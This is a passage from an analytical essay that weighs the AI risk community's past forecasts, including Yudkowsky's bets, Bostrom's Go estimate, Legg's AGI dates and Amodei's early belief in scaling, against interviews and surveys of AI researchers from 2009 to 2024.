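where p is his probability that AI ends the world in time and r is the yearly rate at which he discounts future money. If r is zero, p must be above 50 percent. If r is 2 percent, p need only be above about 35 percent. Above 5.5 percent he should take the money even if he thinks extinction is impossible. The economist Scott Sumner commented that nobody repays a mortgage after the end of the world either, and asked how the bet differed from any other loan.

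Yudkowsky said in the same discussion that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He explained that Caplan had never lost a public bet and he himself had just lost two large ones, so he had the humorous idea of using Caplan's luck to help humanity survive. He conceded that people might draw conclusions from his instinct that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for. The bet is good evidence that he took extinction within thirteen years seriously, but we can't infer a probability from it, and it won't resolve until 2030.

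Very few people have joined Yudkowsky in betting against Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports that Greg Colburn accepted the same terms, taking $250 and agreeing to repay $500, and says that none of Yudkowsky's "legions of disciples" had tried to before. A worried person could have many reasons for not borrowing money from Caplan, so the lack of takers is only a weak sign that others in the community were less pessimistic about 2030.

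### ChatGPT and kindergarten

In December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yudkowsky tried to calm the excitement on Twitter. He wrote that he could be wrong, but guessed that scaling ChatGPT alone would not produce AGI and that AGI would take surprisingly long to arrive. He added that parents conceiving a child then might have a fair chance of seeing it live to start kindergarten.

An American child conceived that month would start kindergarten in about September 2028, so "surprisingly long" could mean less than six years. The median forecast of AI researchers surveyed in 2019 was 2060, so the post would seem sceptical only to someone who already expected AGI very soon.

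The guess about scaling is hard to grade because AI companies have done more than make their networks bigger. They have also trained them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and given them tools and more time to work. Even if people one day agree that such a system is AGI, they can still argue about whether scaling alone produced it. Yudkowsky doubted that scaling would be enough even after he had seen ChatGPT, so supporters can't credit him with the scaling hypothesis. He has a better claim to have been right that 2050, the median date for transformative AI in Cotra's 2020 report, was too late.

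### Too slow on Go

Members of the community sometimes expected progress too late rather than too early, so we can't correct their forecasts simply by pushing the dates back. Garfinkel names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, along with Yudkowsky, as most responsible for developing and popularising worries about AI. Go programs had been gaining about one rank a year when Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that, at that rate, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, in March 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, a year later.

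Bostrom's estimate for Go applied only if progress continued at its existing rate. Progress sped up when DeepMind combined deep learning with far more compute than earlier Go projects had used. Bostrom extrapolated the earlier trend correctly but didn't foresee this change.

Yudkowsky bet on the same question. In the discussion under Caplan's announcement, he said that one of his two lost bets, each worth several thousand dollars, had been against AlphaGo beating Lee. He didn't give the odds, and a sensible bet can lose. He also said he had bet on the same side as the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, so they had been wrong too.

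I expect these misses to trouble a supporter more than the one about nanotechnology, which had nothing to do with neural networks. AlphaGo was deep learning's most famous success up to that time, and it came when the community was already warning the public about AI. The community's two best-known thinkers did no worse than the superforecasters, but the claim that they foresaw deep learning's progress is true only if they did better.

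### Pioneers and reliable forecasters

Ngo objected to the whole method in a reply to Garfinkel. He argued that people with no embarrassing forecasts have mostly avoided making big claims, largely because they lacked the early insights to make them. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" in a new field. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deferring to someone is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and for that he would defer to Yudkowsky more than to almost anyone else.

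Without disputing that Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, Garfinkel denied that this makes his probabilities unusually reliable. For example, the first person to take the covid lab-leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge today of whether it is true. People can be early to a theory because they are more confident than the evidence warrants, and they may also grow attached to it. Someone who first dismisses a theory and later accepts it has at least shown that they can change their mind.

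Ngo and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about whether the exact probabilities matter. Ngo argued that if Yudkowsky's probabilities were twice as high as they should be, this would rarely change which AI safety research to fund. Shah answered with the example of pandemics. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, a figure he had heard secondhand as Yudkowsky's, then preventing a pandemic from causing extinction matters only in the one case in 10,000 where AI doesn't. If the chance is below 50 percent, the same work keeps more than half its value. Ngo proposed dividing resources among several people's worldviews instead of adopting any one person's numbers, but Shah pointed out that someone still has to decide the size of each share.

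Ngo also thought the effective altruism movement's shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was more compelling evidence than anything in the post. The shift provides independent support only to the extent that people examined the arguments and found them good, rather than deferring to him.

Yudkowsky is also only one person. Garfinkel got the impression from reading old documents that the surrounding community's record was worse than he had realised too, but his post doesn't document this. Supporters can fairly exclude the dates Yudkowsky got wrong from the community's record, but they must then also exclude his successes, including his early alarm about AI.

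### Garfinkel's second thoughts

After a long public discussion, Garfinkel published criticisms of his own post. Its central claim was that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject at length. Garfinkel now thought he had not supported this claim well enough, because he had listed failures without weighing them against Yudkowsky's long study of the problem and his role in inventing the arguments. He said he should have either defended the claim properly or offered the list only as some evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability.

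Garfinkel also regretted not explaining how he had found the examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing-list discussions and come to believe that a dramatic, confident prediction had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked the cases that came to mind. When he realised he might not be able to defend the general pattern, he kept the cases and labelled them "cherry-picked". The original post warned that a fuller survey would surely look better for Yudkowsky. Garfinkel thought a one-sided list was fair here because Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his own successes.

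A list like this can prove that serious failures happened, but not how common they were. If a forecaster made a hundred predictions, we could compile the same list of ten failures whether he got ninety right or only nine.

The examples Garfinkel wanted to revise concern arguments about danger. About Yudkowsky's belief in a very fast takeoff, he would have claimed only that high confidence in it was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s. He might have dropped his criticism of "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about consistent preferences to predict how advanced AI will behave. He did not withdraw the examples about forecasts of nanotechnology and superhuman AI, and he still saw a substantial bias towards drama and overconfidence in the record.

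### Which claim the misses damage

These misses are compatible with the mildest version of the claim, that members of the community were open to AI mattering a great deal. In 2001 Yudkowsky was, if anything, too open to it. The misses do count against the claim that members gave better dates and probabilities than mainstream experts, because the community's two most influential thinkers were wrong on several of the few dated questions we can check. But they can't refute that claim without evidence that mainstream experts did at least as well on the same questions.

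The mixed record most weakens the claim that we should give members' present forecasts extra weight, especially forecasts of near-certain catastrophe. Yudkowsky's early writing is a reason to take his ideas seriously but to discount his confidence in them.

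## What each group forecast in interviews and surveys, 2009 to 2024

The community's misses matter less if mainstream experts were further off. Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who posted as XiXiDu, tried to find out what experts were predicting at the time. From 2011 to 2013, he published interviews in which he put much the same questions to AI researchers and a few other people (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). He told them by email that he was not a journalist, had no formal academic ties, and wanted to learn how academics saw the risks from AI.

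### Kruel's interviews

Kruel asked his interviewees by what year they would give human-level AI a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, assuming no global catastrophe interfered. Several objected that "human-level" had no definite meaning. He later asked instead about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which is the wording in *Interview series on risks from AI*.

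Nils Nilsson, one of AI's founding researchers, chose as his benchmark machines that could do about 80 percent of human jobs at least as well as people. He gave this a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 90 percent by 2100. He also called LessWrong's goals extremely important, though he put the chance of AI causing human extinction this century at 0.01 percent.

Kruel published Nilsson's answers with those of three other academics, none of whom gave a date. Hector Levesque, who studies how to represent knowledge in computers, answered "No idea". David Plaisted said that human-level AI always comes later than people expect and that he didn't know how long it might take. Peter Bentley called human-level intelligence a largely meaningless phrase, found the discussion a little silly, and wished the field were on track to build "something as clever as a frog".

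Other interviewees were more willing to commit themselves:

| Interviewee | Work | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | AGI research | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Monica Anderson | founder of a company pursuing AGI | 2020 | 2026 | 2034 |
| Abram Demski | doctoral student interested in AGI | 2017 | 2027 | 2062 |
| J. Storrs Hall | writer on AGI and machine ethics | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 |
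| Eray Ozkural | AGI research | 2025 | 2030 | 2045 |
| Pei Wang | AGI research | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Laurent Orseau | AGI research | 2017 | 2032 | 2100 |
| Nils Nilsson | planning and robotics | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
| Brandon Rohrer | engineering at a national laboratory | 2032 | 2052 | 2072 |
| Michael Littman | machine learning | 2050 | 2062 | 2112 |
| Tim Finin | computer science | about 2031 | about 2111 | about 2211 |
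| Kevin Korb | Bayesian reasoning and machine learning | 2050 | 2200 | 2500 |
| John Tromp | algorithms and board games | — | not by about 2050 | — |
| Michael Dyer | language processing | — | no percentages; about 2100 or later | — |
| Peter Gacs | theory of computation | — | — | about 2091 or later |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber | neural networks and AGI | — | no date | — |

Nobody's median fell between 2032 and 2050. The seven people with earlier medians all worked on general AI or had made it their main subject, while the five with later medians worked on more conventional problems. Shane Legg of DeepMind, whom Kruel also interviewed, fits the pattern with a median of 2028.

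People's level of worry about AI explains their dates much less well. In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Wang compared making AI provably friendly with making a baby provably ethical, and Hall drew almost the same comparison. Both thought it unreasonable to demand such proof, and both gave a median of 2030. Nilsson was far more sympathetic to the community and gave a date twenty years later. Demski, who had once discussed working with Yudkowsky, was closer to the community than most. He gave one of the earliest medians, 2027, but warned that he had doubled and halved his estimates within the few minutes he spent thinking about them.

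Schmidhuber has no date in the table because Kruel did not ask him for one. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Kruel asked how likely it was that an AI at or below human level would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. Schmidhuber answered "High for the next few decades", mostly because he thought some of his own group's work was close to achieving this. That work included the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is useful. So he expected dramatic progress early, but from methods that have little to do with today's language models.

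The early group's record is mixed. Loosemore gave even odds that machines would generally be as good as people at science and engineering by 2020, and 90 percent by 2025, but they were not by either date. The median dates of 2030 and 2032 have not yet passed. Some narrower forecasts are easier to judge. Anderson gave a 50 percent chance that a program would truly understand a human language as well as a fourteen-year-old does by 2018, and 90 percent by 2022. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so she was close if its conversation counts as understanding, which people still dispute. Ozkural correctly expected training to be the most expensive part of building an AI, but his guess of $10 million and ten years to teach one basic science was far from what companies now spend. Tromp's belief that computers would be good only at well-defined and specialised tasks for about forty years already looks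 wrong.

Kruel's sample has obvious problems. He wrote to people who were famous or had a Wikipedia page, people LessWrong readers suggested, and people he found by searching for terms such as "AIXI", a mathematical model of an ideal agent that mainly interests AGI researchers. Most of the people he approached early on never replied, including Marvin Minsky, the first person he wrote to. One person who declined to answer said he might say more in private, in a bar. Another called speculation about AI a waste of time because the field was stuck until someone comparable to Newton or Einstein came along.

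People like that would presumably have given late dates, so leaving them out makes the researchers look more optimistic than they were. The middle of the twelve dated medians in the table is 2031, or 2041 if we count Tromp and Dyer as expecting AI after 2050. Littman told Kruel, in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, that the survey was more informative about researchers' state of mind than about the future. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), more than a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he still thought human-level AI was very far off.

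### What the community's own members expected

If the AI risk community saw AI coming while researchers didn't, its members' dates from these years should be clearly earlier. They weren't.

LessWrong's census asked the site's readers when the singularity would happen. The median answer was 2067 in 2009 and 2080 in 2011, so the median forecast moved 13 years later just before deep learning took off. The singularity is a later milestone than human-level AI, and some readers may have expected decades between them. Even so, the median respondent probably did not expect human-level AI soon.

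The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, also held a conference on machine intelligence in 2011. Thirty-five participants answered a survey, and their median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, the same as Nilsson's. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, reviewed the evidence in "When Will AI Be Created?" (2013) and declined to pick a date. He concluded that nobody could be confident that AI would arrive within thirty years or that it would take more than a hundred.

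One commenter under the Schmidhuber interview, a small donor to the Singularity Institute, gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2050, 50 percent by 2150 and 80 percent by 2300. He reasoned that AI needed between three and seven more fundamental innovations on the scale of information theory, and that these arrive about once every 25 years. That rate would put human-level AI between 2086 and 2186, later than the 2050 to 2150 he derived from it. Another commenter replied that the number of people working on hard technical problems was growing exponentially, so innovations should come faster over time.

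The donor also proposed, as a milestone, a program that compressed images of Manhattan so well that, when fed random numbers, it produced new street scenes realistic enough to fool people. In 2011 that goal seemed to him "impossibly distant". About a decade later, image generators could do something very similar after learning from huge collections of pictures, much as he had suggested.

People building AGI were more optimistic than people worrying about it. Ben Goertzel and two colleagues surveyed participants at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. A commenter on Schmidhuber's answers recalled that the survey's forecasts peaked sharply within the next few decades, roughly the rest of the researchers' careers, and then fell away. From talking to such researchers, he suspected that many of them thought their own approach had a good chance, and that if they couldn't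 build AGI, nobody could. If he was right, their short timelines partly reflected faith in their own projects, which is a reason to discount the early medians in Kruel's table too.

In a larger comparison in 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked four groups, including participants at an AGI conference and the hundred most cited authors in AI, when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers from the 170 people who replied were 2022 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. Among the 29 replies from the most cited authors, the median for 50 percent was 2050.

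These numbers are evidence against the claim that the community had shorter timelines than the experts. The most cited researchers and the participants at Bostrom's 2011 Oxford conference gave the same median, and LessWrong's readers gave a later date for their own, more demanding milestone. The Oxford participants don't seem to have been more open to rapid progress either, since they gave 2028 for a 10 percent chance, six years later than the people Müller and Bostrom surveyed. The main reservation is that fewer than a third of the people Müller and Bostrom invited replied, and researchers who found the question silly probably ignored it.

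### The wording problem

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. About 21 percent of those she contacted replied, 352 in all. Scott Alexander's blog post *Through a Glass Darkly* describes the results.

Grace asked researchers about human-level AI in two ways and got very different answers, which Yudkowsky cited in his fire alarm essay. Researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, gave a median of 2061. Others first answered questions about particular occupations and then said when machines could do every occupation, giving a median of 2138. The change of wording moved the date by 77 years, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

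Researchers also gave different forecasts when asked for a probability instead of a year. When Grace asked them for the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50 percent chance of existing, the median answer was forty years away. When she asked for the probability that it would exist in forty years, the median answer was 30 percent. This is also why published accounts of the survey disagree. Levermore gives its median as 2056, which is 2016 plus forty years, while Alexander gives 2061.

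Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never thought about the question in these terms. Many of them built vision systems or programmed robot arms, and they made up an opinion when the survey email arrived. If so, "AI researchers expected human-level AI in 2061" is only a loose description of what they believed. The same survey produced both 2061 and 2138, so a Critic can quote the later date to show that experts were blind, and a defender can quote the earlier one to show that they were sensible.

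### Grading the 2016 milestones

Nobody can score these dates yet, but Grace also asked about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a good high school history essay and winning the World Series of Poker. In February 2023, Levermore judged that ten had happened, and estimated from the researchers' answers that they had expected about nine.

The researchers' Brier score of 0.21 got worse when Levermore made their forecasts either later or earlier. They would have scored 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. He also shuffled the forecasts at random among the milestones and got 0.31, which suggests that the researchers had some idea of which tasks would be easier.

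One reader of the analysis was less impressed. Answering 50 percent to every question would have scored 0.25, and the reader took this to mean that the researchers had only just beaten random guessing. Levermore replied that random guessing would do much worse, and the reader conceded the point. The survey used probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent, and choosing among those at random gives an average score of about 0.36.

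Levermore was right about random guessing, but giving every milestone the same probability is a harder test. Ten of 32 milestones is 31 percent. Someone who knew that share in advance, but not which milestones would make up the ten, could have said 31 percent every time and scored 0.215, practically the same as the researchers. Nobody knew the share in advance, so the researchers deserve credit for getting the overall pace about right, but their knowledge of particular tasks added very little to the score.

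The score also depends on a few disputable grades. Levermore counted the history essay as not yet achieved, while Alexander, who graded the list later in 2023, counted it as achieved. Changing that one grade raises the Brier score to about 0.24, and one more change of the same kind would raise it above 0.25. Levermore estimated that 7 to 15 of the milestones had happened. But he also rounded each forecast down to the nearest of the three probabilities, which he thinks made the researchers look slightly worse than they were.

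Alexander used a simpler test, comparing the median date for each milestone with the year it happened. He found that six came sooner than the researchers expected and six came later. The only outcome outside their 90 percent range was AI's failure to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. He judged the researchers' sense of the overall pace "just right", but wrote that he would have been in awe of them if he hadn't seen the results when Grace asked again.

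### The same questions six years later

AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording. It had 740 respondents, and only 45 of them had taken part in 2016. By Alexander's count, nine milestones then came earlier than the researchers' median forecasts, and none came on time or later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10 percent chance of happening so soon.

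AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals in 2019, but the 2022 median forecast for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 2027. AI could also already write simple sorting programs in Python, but the researchers expected it to do so in 2025.

Perhaps the respondents assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about things that had already been done, and looked for a harder interpretation. Alexander checked this explanation against five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. Nobody had reached them when the respondents answered, so they had no such reason to look for a harder interpretation. They expected the milestones to take between four and ten years.

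They were no better at predicting the order in which milestones would be reached. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2. They still expected the Angry Birds milestone to come first.

Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was lucky. In his account, researchers predict about three years for easy-sounding tasks, five to ten for medium ones and about fifty for hard ones, whatever year it is. The 2016 data fit this fairly well, since the median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones. People who always say "ten years" will look accurate if they happen to be asked ten years beforehand. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. That is halfway between the six years expected if researchers always gave the same number of years and the zero expected if their forecasts were perfectly stable.

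This weakens the best evidence that mainstream experts understood where deep learning was going, though less so for mathematics, where the researchers did revise their forecasts. In 2016 their median forecast for when AI would match the best competitors in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, was 2051. For proving new theorems good enough for a top journal, it was 2066. By 2022 the medians were 2027 and 2037.

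The change made the forecast more accurate. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the problems from the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. A strict judge might not count this result because it wasn't achieved under contest conditions. If it does count, the 2016 researchers' forecast was 26 years too late, and the 2022 researchers' forecast was less than two years too late.

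The researchers' 2016 forecasts for physical tasks and games were too early. They expected robots to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021 and programs to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020. Levermore and Alexander both thought that neither had happened by 2023. Levermore's general impression was that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, but more slowly in games and robotics. These errors partly cancelled out, which helps explain why the overall count was so close.

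Fifteen of the original median forecasts fall in 2026. By early 2023, Levermore had marked six of those milestones as achieved, including transcribing speech as well as a human and answering open-ended questions well. He had not marked the other nine, which included assembling any Lego set, beating humans in a five-kilometre race and writing a song that reaches the US Top 40. Grading the list again at the end of this year would test the 2016 group's forecasts much better than either Levermore or Alexander could.

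### When the dates moved apart

The community's dates became earlier than the researchers' only after large language models had begun to work. Alexander compares the forecasts from 2020, when Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy put transformative AI at 2052 and the surveyed researchers' dates were in the 2060s. He considers these close, and both were much earlier than the popular view that it would take centuries or never happen. By 2022 Cotra had moved her date to 2040, partly because GPT models had impressed her more than she expected, while the researchers' headline date had hardly changed since 2016.

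Researchers then shortened their forecasts too. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and published the results in January 2024. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for automating every occupation fell even further, to 2116, but was still nearly seventy years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence, although the two questions describe much the same thing.

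Cotra is one forecaster, and her milestone differs from the survey's, but the comparison suggests that someone in the community reacted to language models a year or two before the typical researcher. If AI does arrive early, anyone deciding in 2022 whose dates to trust would have done better to choose hers. Reacting early to language models is still a much smaller achievement than it would have been to foresee the rise of deep learning in 2011, when the community's readers were guessing 2080.

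A fair comparison would need both groups to answer the same short-term questions. Levermore thought the average effective altruist might forecast AI better than the average expert, and he proposed collecting forecasts from both so they could be compared ten years later.

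## Whether the pioneers of scaling at DeepMind and OpenAI count as AI risk thinkers

Shane Legg had already co-founded DeepMind when he told Kruel in 2011 that his median estimate for human-level AI was 2028 and that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". LessWrong's readers that year put the singularity at 2080. If Legg counts as an AI risk thinker, the community had a member who expected rapid progress before deep learning took off, but if he counts as a mainstream expert, his forecast is evidence that the community lagged behind people building AI.

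The same problem arises with several others who made good early forecasts about neural networks. To give credit fairly, we need to know when each of them made their forecasts and when they began to worry about catastrophe.

### Shane Legg

Legg made his forecast before DeepMind existed. He told TIME in 2023 that he made the forecast while working as a software engineer, after reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Elsewhere he dated it to 1999. He took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university and start a doctorate in AI in 2003.

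In the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) gave 2025 as his most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his mean, and he was 90 percent confident that it would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He expected the fastest supercomputer to perform about 10^18 operations per second by 2020, which happened in 2022. But he thought the main obstacle was now finding the right algorithms rather than computing power, and he looked to neuroscience for hints. He guessed that within ten years deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning, or one of several other methods could do what the brain's cortex does. Legg was early about the date and partly right about the method, but he did not hold the scaling hypothesis.

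Carl Shulman, a writer on AI risk, challenged the forecast in the comments. He asked how Legg could be 90 percent sure of an eighteen-year window when people who knew as much about AI and the brain, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing had similar estimates, though he admitted that his sample was probably biased. He also said that most AGI researchers he knew never mentioned AGI in their papers, for fear of looking like cranks. If that was common, experts were less sceptical than their published views suggested.

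In December 2011 Legg described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that rises quickly to a peak and falls away slowly. For a curve that starts in year s,

mode = s + e^(μ − σ²)

median = s + e^μ

mean = s + e^(μ + σ²/2)

where μ sets how far off the date is and σ sets how uncertain it is. With a start in 2011, his mode of 2025 and mean of 2028 give a σ of about 0.36 and a median of 2027. The curve reaches 10 percent in 2021 and 90 percent in 2036. Legg's answers to Kruel that year were 2018, 2028 and 2050. The medians nearly agree, but the later dates don't. He had told Kruel there was a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would come after 2050, while the curve makes that chance less than 1 percent.

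On Legg's curve, half the probability falls before the end of 2026. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, a doubter who gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving that soon will have assigned 1.8 times as much probability to the actual outcome as Legg did. That is a small advantage, and arrival in the next few years would probably reverse it.

Legg also made a forecast that we can already judge. He expected "an impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, would have learnt nearly all of this by itself, and would solve simple problems that were new to it. When that date arrived, one LessWrong commenter thought researchers had rudimentary versions of each skill but nobody had tried to combine them. DeepMind came close in 2022 with Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures, chat and stack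 blocks with a robot arm, though it did not process sound. Legg's date was two or three years too early, which is good for a forecast of that kind from 2011. But his own company built Gato, so he was partly forecasting the success of his own plans.

Legg's concern about AI also predates deep learning's successes. The Singularity Institute, later MIRI, awarded him a $10,000 prize, and he finished his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008. In 2011 he ranked AI slightly above engineered pathogens as a danger. When Kruel asked him about the chance of badly built AI causing human extinction within about a year of reaching human level, Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. He wanted much more money spent on the problem. However, he doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe before knowing how it would work, and he called purely abstract analysis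 of the question "very shaky", so he had little faith in the method MIRI was using.

Legg seems to have made his forecast before he became concerned about AI risk, but both the forecast and the concern were public by 2011. The dates are no reason to exclude him from the AI risk community.

He has kept to 2028 ever since, although the milestone may have changed. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* dates the interview to December 2025 and praises him for giving the same odds of "minimal AGI" since 2009. His 2009 post refers instead to "roughly human level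 AGI". He may have meant the same thing by both phrases, but if he meant in 2009 what he now calls full AGI, his forecast has slipped to the early 2030s.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis met Legg in 2009 at University College London. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, intending to build AGI. The prediction about Go that Yudkowsky praised came true, but it was about what Hassabis's own lab could do. Unlike Legg, Hassabis isn't known for giving an early probability or date for AGI that we could score.

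Hassabis chose to co-found DeepMind with Legg, who openly called AI the greatest danger of the century, so he must have known the argument, but that doesn't show he accepted it. His later actions are better evidence. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the press reported that its founders had insisted on an ethics board, and in May 2023 Hassabis and Legg both signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis is a borderline case of an AI risk thinker because he bet on AGI about four years before the 2014 reports.

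### Dario Amodei

Amodei came closer than either of them to the scaling hypothesis. When Patel asked him how he had arrived at it, in the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Amodei said he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early writing by about 2005 and thought AI was far away. He changed his mind after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet did far better than earlier programs at recognising images. He then joined the Chinese company Baidu, which asked his team to build the best speech recognition system they could. He added layers, trained networks for longer and gave them more data, and each change improved the results in a regular way.

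Amodei called this "beginner's luck". At first he assumed the pattern was specific to speech. Between 2014 and 2017 he found it again in video games and robotics and concluded that it was general. He thought most researchers were too absorbed in their own problem to compare it with others. In robotics, for example, they saw that scaling had failed but didn't realize it had failed because they had too little data.

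The evidence for these dates is mostly his own memory. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he had written a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, when OpenAI's first GPT model had just come out. OpenAI published that model in June 2018, so he may have misremembered the year or meant that colleagues had it working earlier. Either date is well before GPT-3, and Yudkowsky credited him with the prediction in 2021.

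The evidence of Amodei's concern is firmer because other people recorded it at the time. In October 2013 Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford, attended a meeting with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) described him and two other guests as members of the effective altruism community. But according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Holden Karnofsky, one of the guests, opened by saying that he, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt often found themselves calling MIRI's choices a bad strategy.

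Amodei went on to become one of Open Philanthropy's science advisors (Coefficient Giving, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and he helped it by joining a panel that reviewed applications for AI safety grants. In August 2016, Conn (2016), of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, interviewed him about his paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. She introduced the interview by recalling that AI researchers at White House meetings that summer had often insisted that talks cover only short-term issues.

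His advice also informed a public forecast. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) gave at least a 10 percent chance that transformative AI, defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. Karnofsky relied partly on long discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, whom he called close friends. They thought that progress on a fairly small number of problems might be enough to produce transformative AI, and that extending deep learning might solve many of them. Karnofsky suggested that one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning could lead to it.

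The probability wasn't unusual. Karnofsky noted that in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most cited AI researchers had given a median date of 2024 for a 10 percent chance of machines that could do most human professions. His advisors differed in their reason for expecting fast progress. They may also have expected more than they published, and secret forecasts can't be scored. One person who attended a private talk in 2018 recalls that two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

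Amodei was concerned about AI risk, or at least involved with people who were, before he made his forecast. He is the best example of someone from the community who saw scaling coming. But in 2020 he wondered whether training models by trial and error would be more efficient than making them bigger, and the gains from size then surprised him. He told Patel that he had been wrong about most things, but that "Being right about 10% of the stuff" had put him well ahead of many people. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* credits him with a model of scaling that has hardly changed since 2017, but says he once raised his expectations for AI coding too far.

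### Kaplan, Radford, Sutskever and the scaling-law paper

In January 2020 OpenAI turned the belief in scaling into a measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion fragments of text. When a model had enough data and training, its prediction error depended on its number of parameters, N, roughly as

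L = (8.8 · 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters therefore lowered the error by about 5 percent. Similar formulas held for data and compute. The shape of the network mattered surprisingly little, and changing the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The authors saw no sign of the trend ending, though they noted it must flatten out eventually. They predicted that larger models would perform better and would need fewer examples to reach the same performance.

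GPT-3 confirmed the prediction a few months later. Textbooks such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still teach the power law, but the paper's practical advice lasted less well. It implied that a laboratory with a hundred times more compute should make its network about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. Researchers at DeepMind corrected this in 2022 with what became known as the Chinchilla rule. *Towards Trustable Language Models* (2024) explains that the rule is to increase parameters and text in about equal proportion, which here means roughly tenfold each. The original researchers could also forecast only a model's average error and not its abilities, as Amodei, who guided the project, acknowledged to Patel.

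Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, led the research with Sam McCandlish. In 2021 they and two of their co-authors, Amodei and Tom Brown, helped found Anthropic, a company that presented safety as its purpose. Kaplan's forecast therefore came about a year before the clearest early sign that he was concerned about AI risk. He may have been worried already, but the paper is about performance and contains no argument about danger.

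Alec Radford worked on the paper's software and datasets. His larger contribution was the first GPT model, which could do many language tasks after a little extra training. Amodei says the model convinced him that predicting text was "halfway to everywhere". Radford is known for what he built, not for a dated forecast or warnings about catastrophe, so counting him in either group would add little to that group's forecasting record.

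Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Amodei remembers him saying shortly beforehand that the models "just want to learn". This is good second-hand evidence that Sutskever believed in scaling early, but he gave no date or probability in it for any particular achievement. His most visible commitment to safety came in 2023, when he signed the same statement on extinction as Hassabis and began co-leading an OpenAI team working on controlling superintelligent AI. On the public evidence, he was confident in neural networks years before he became prominent for worrying about them.

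### Geoffrey Hinton and late arrivals

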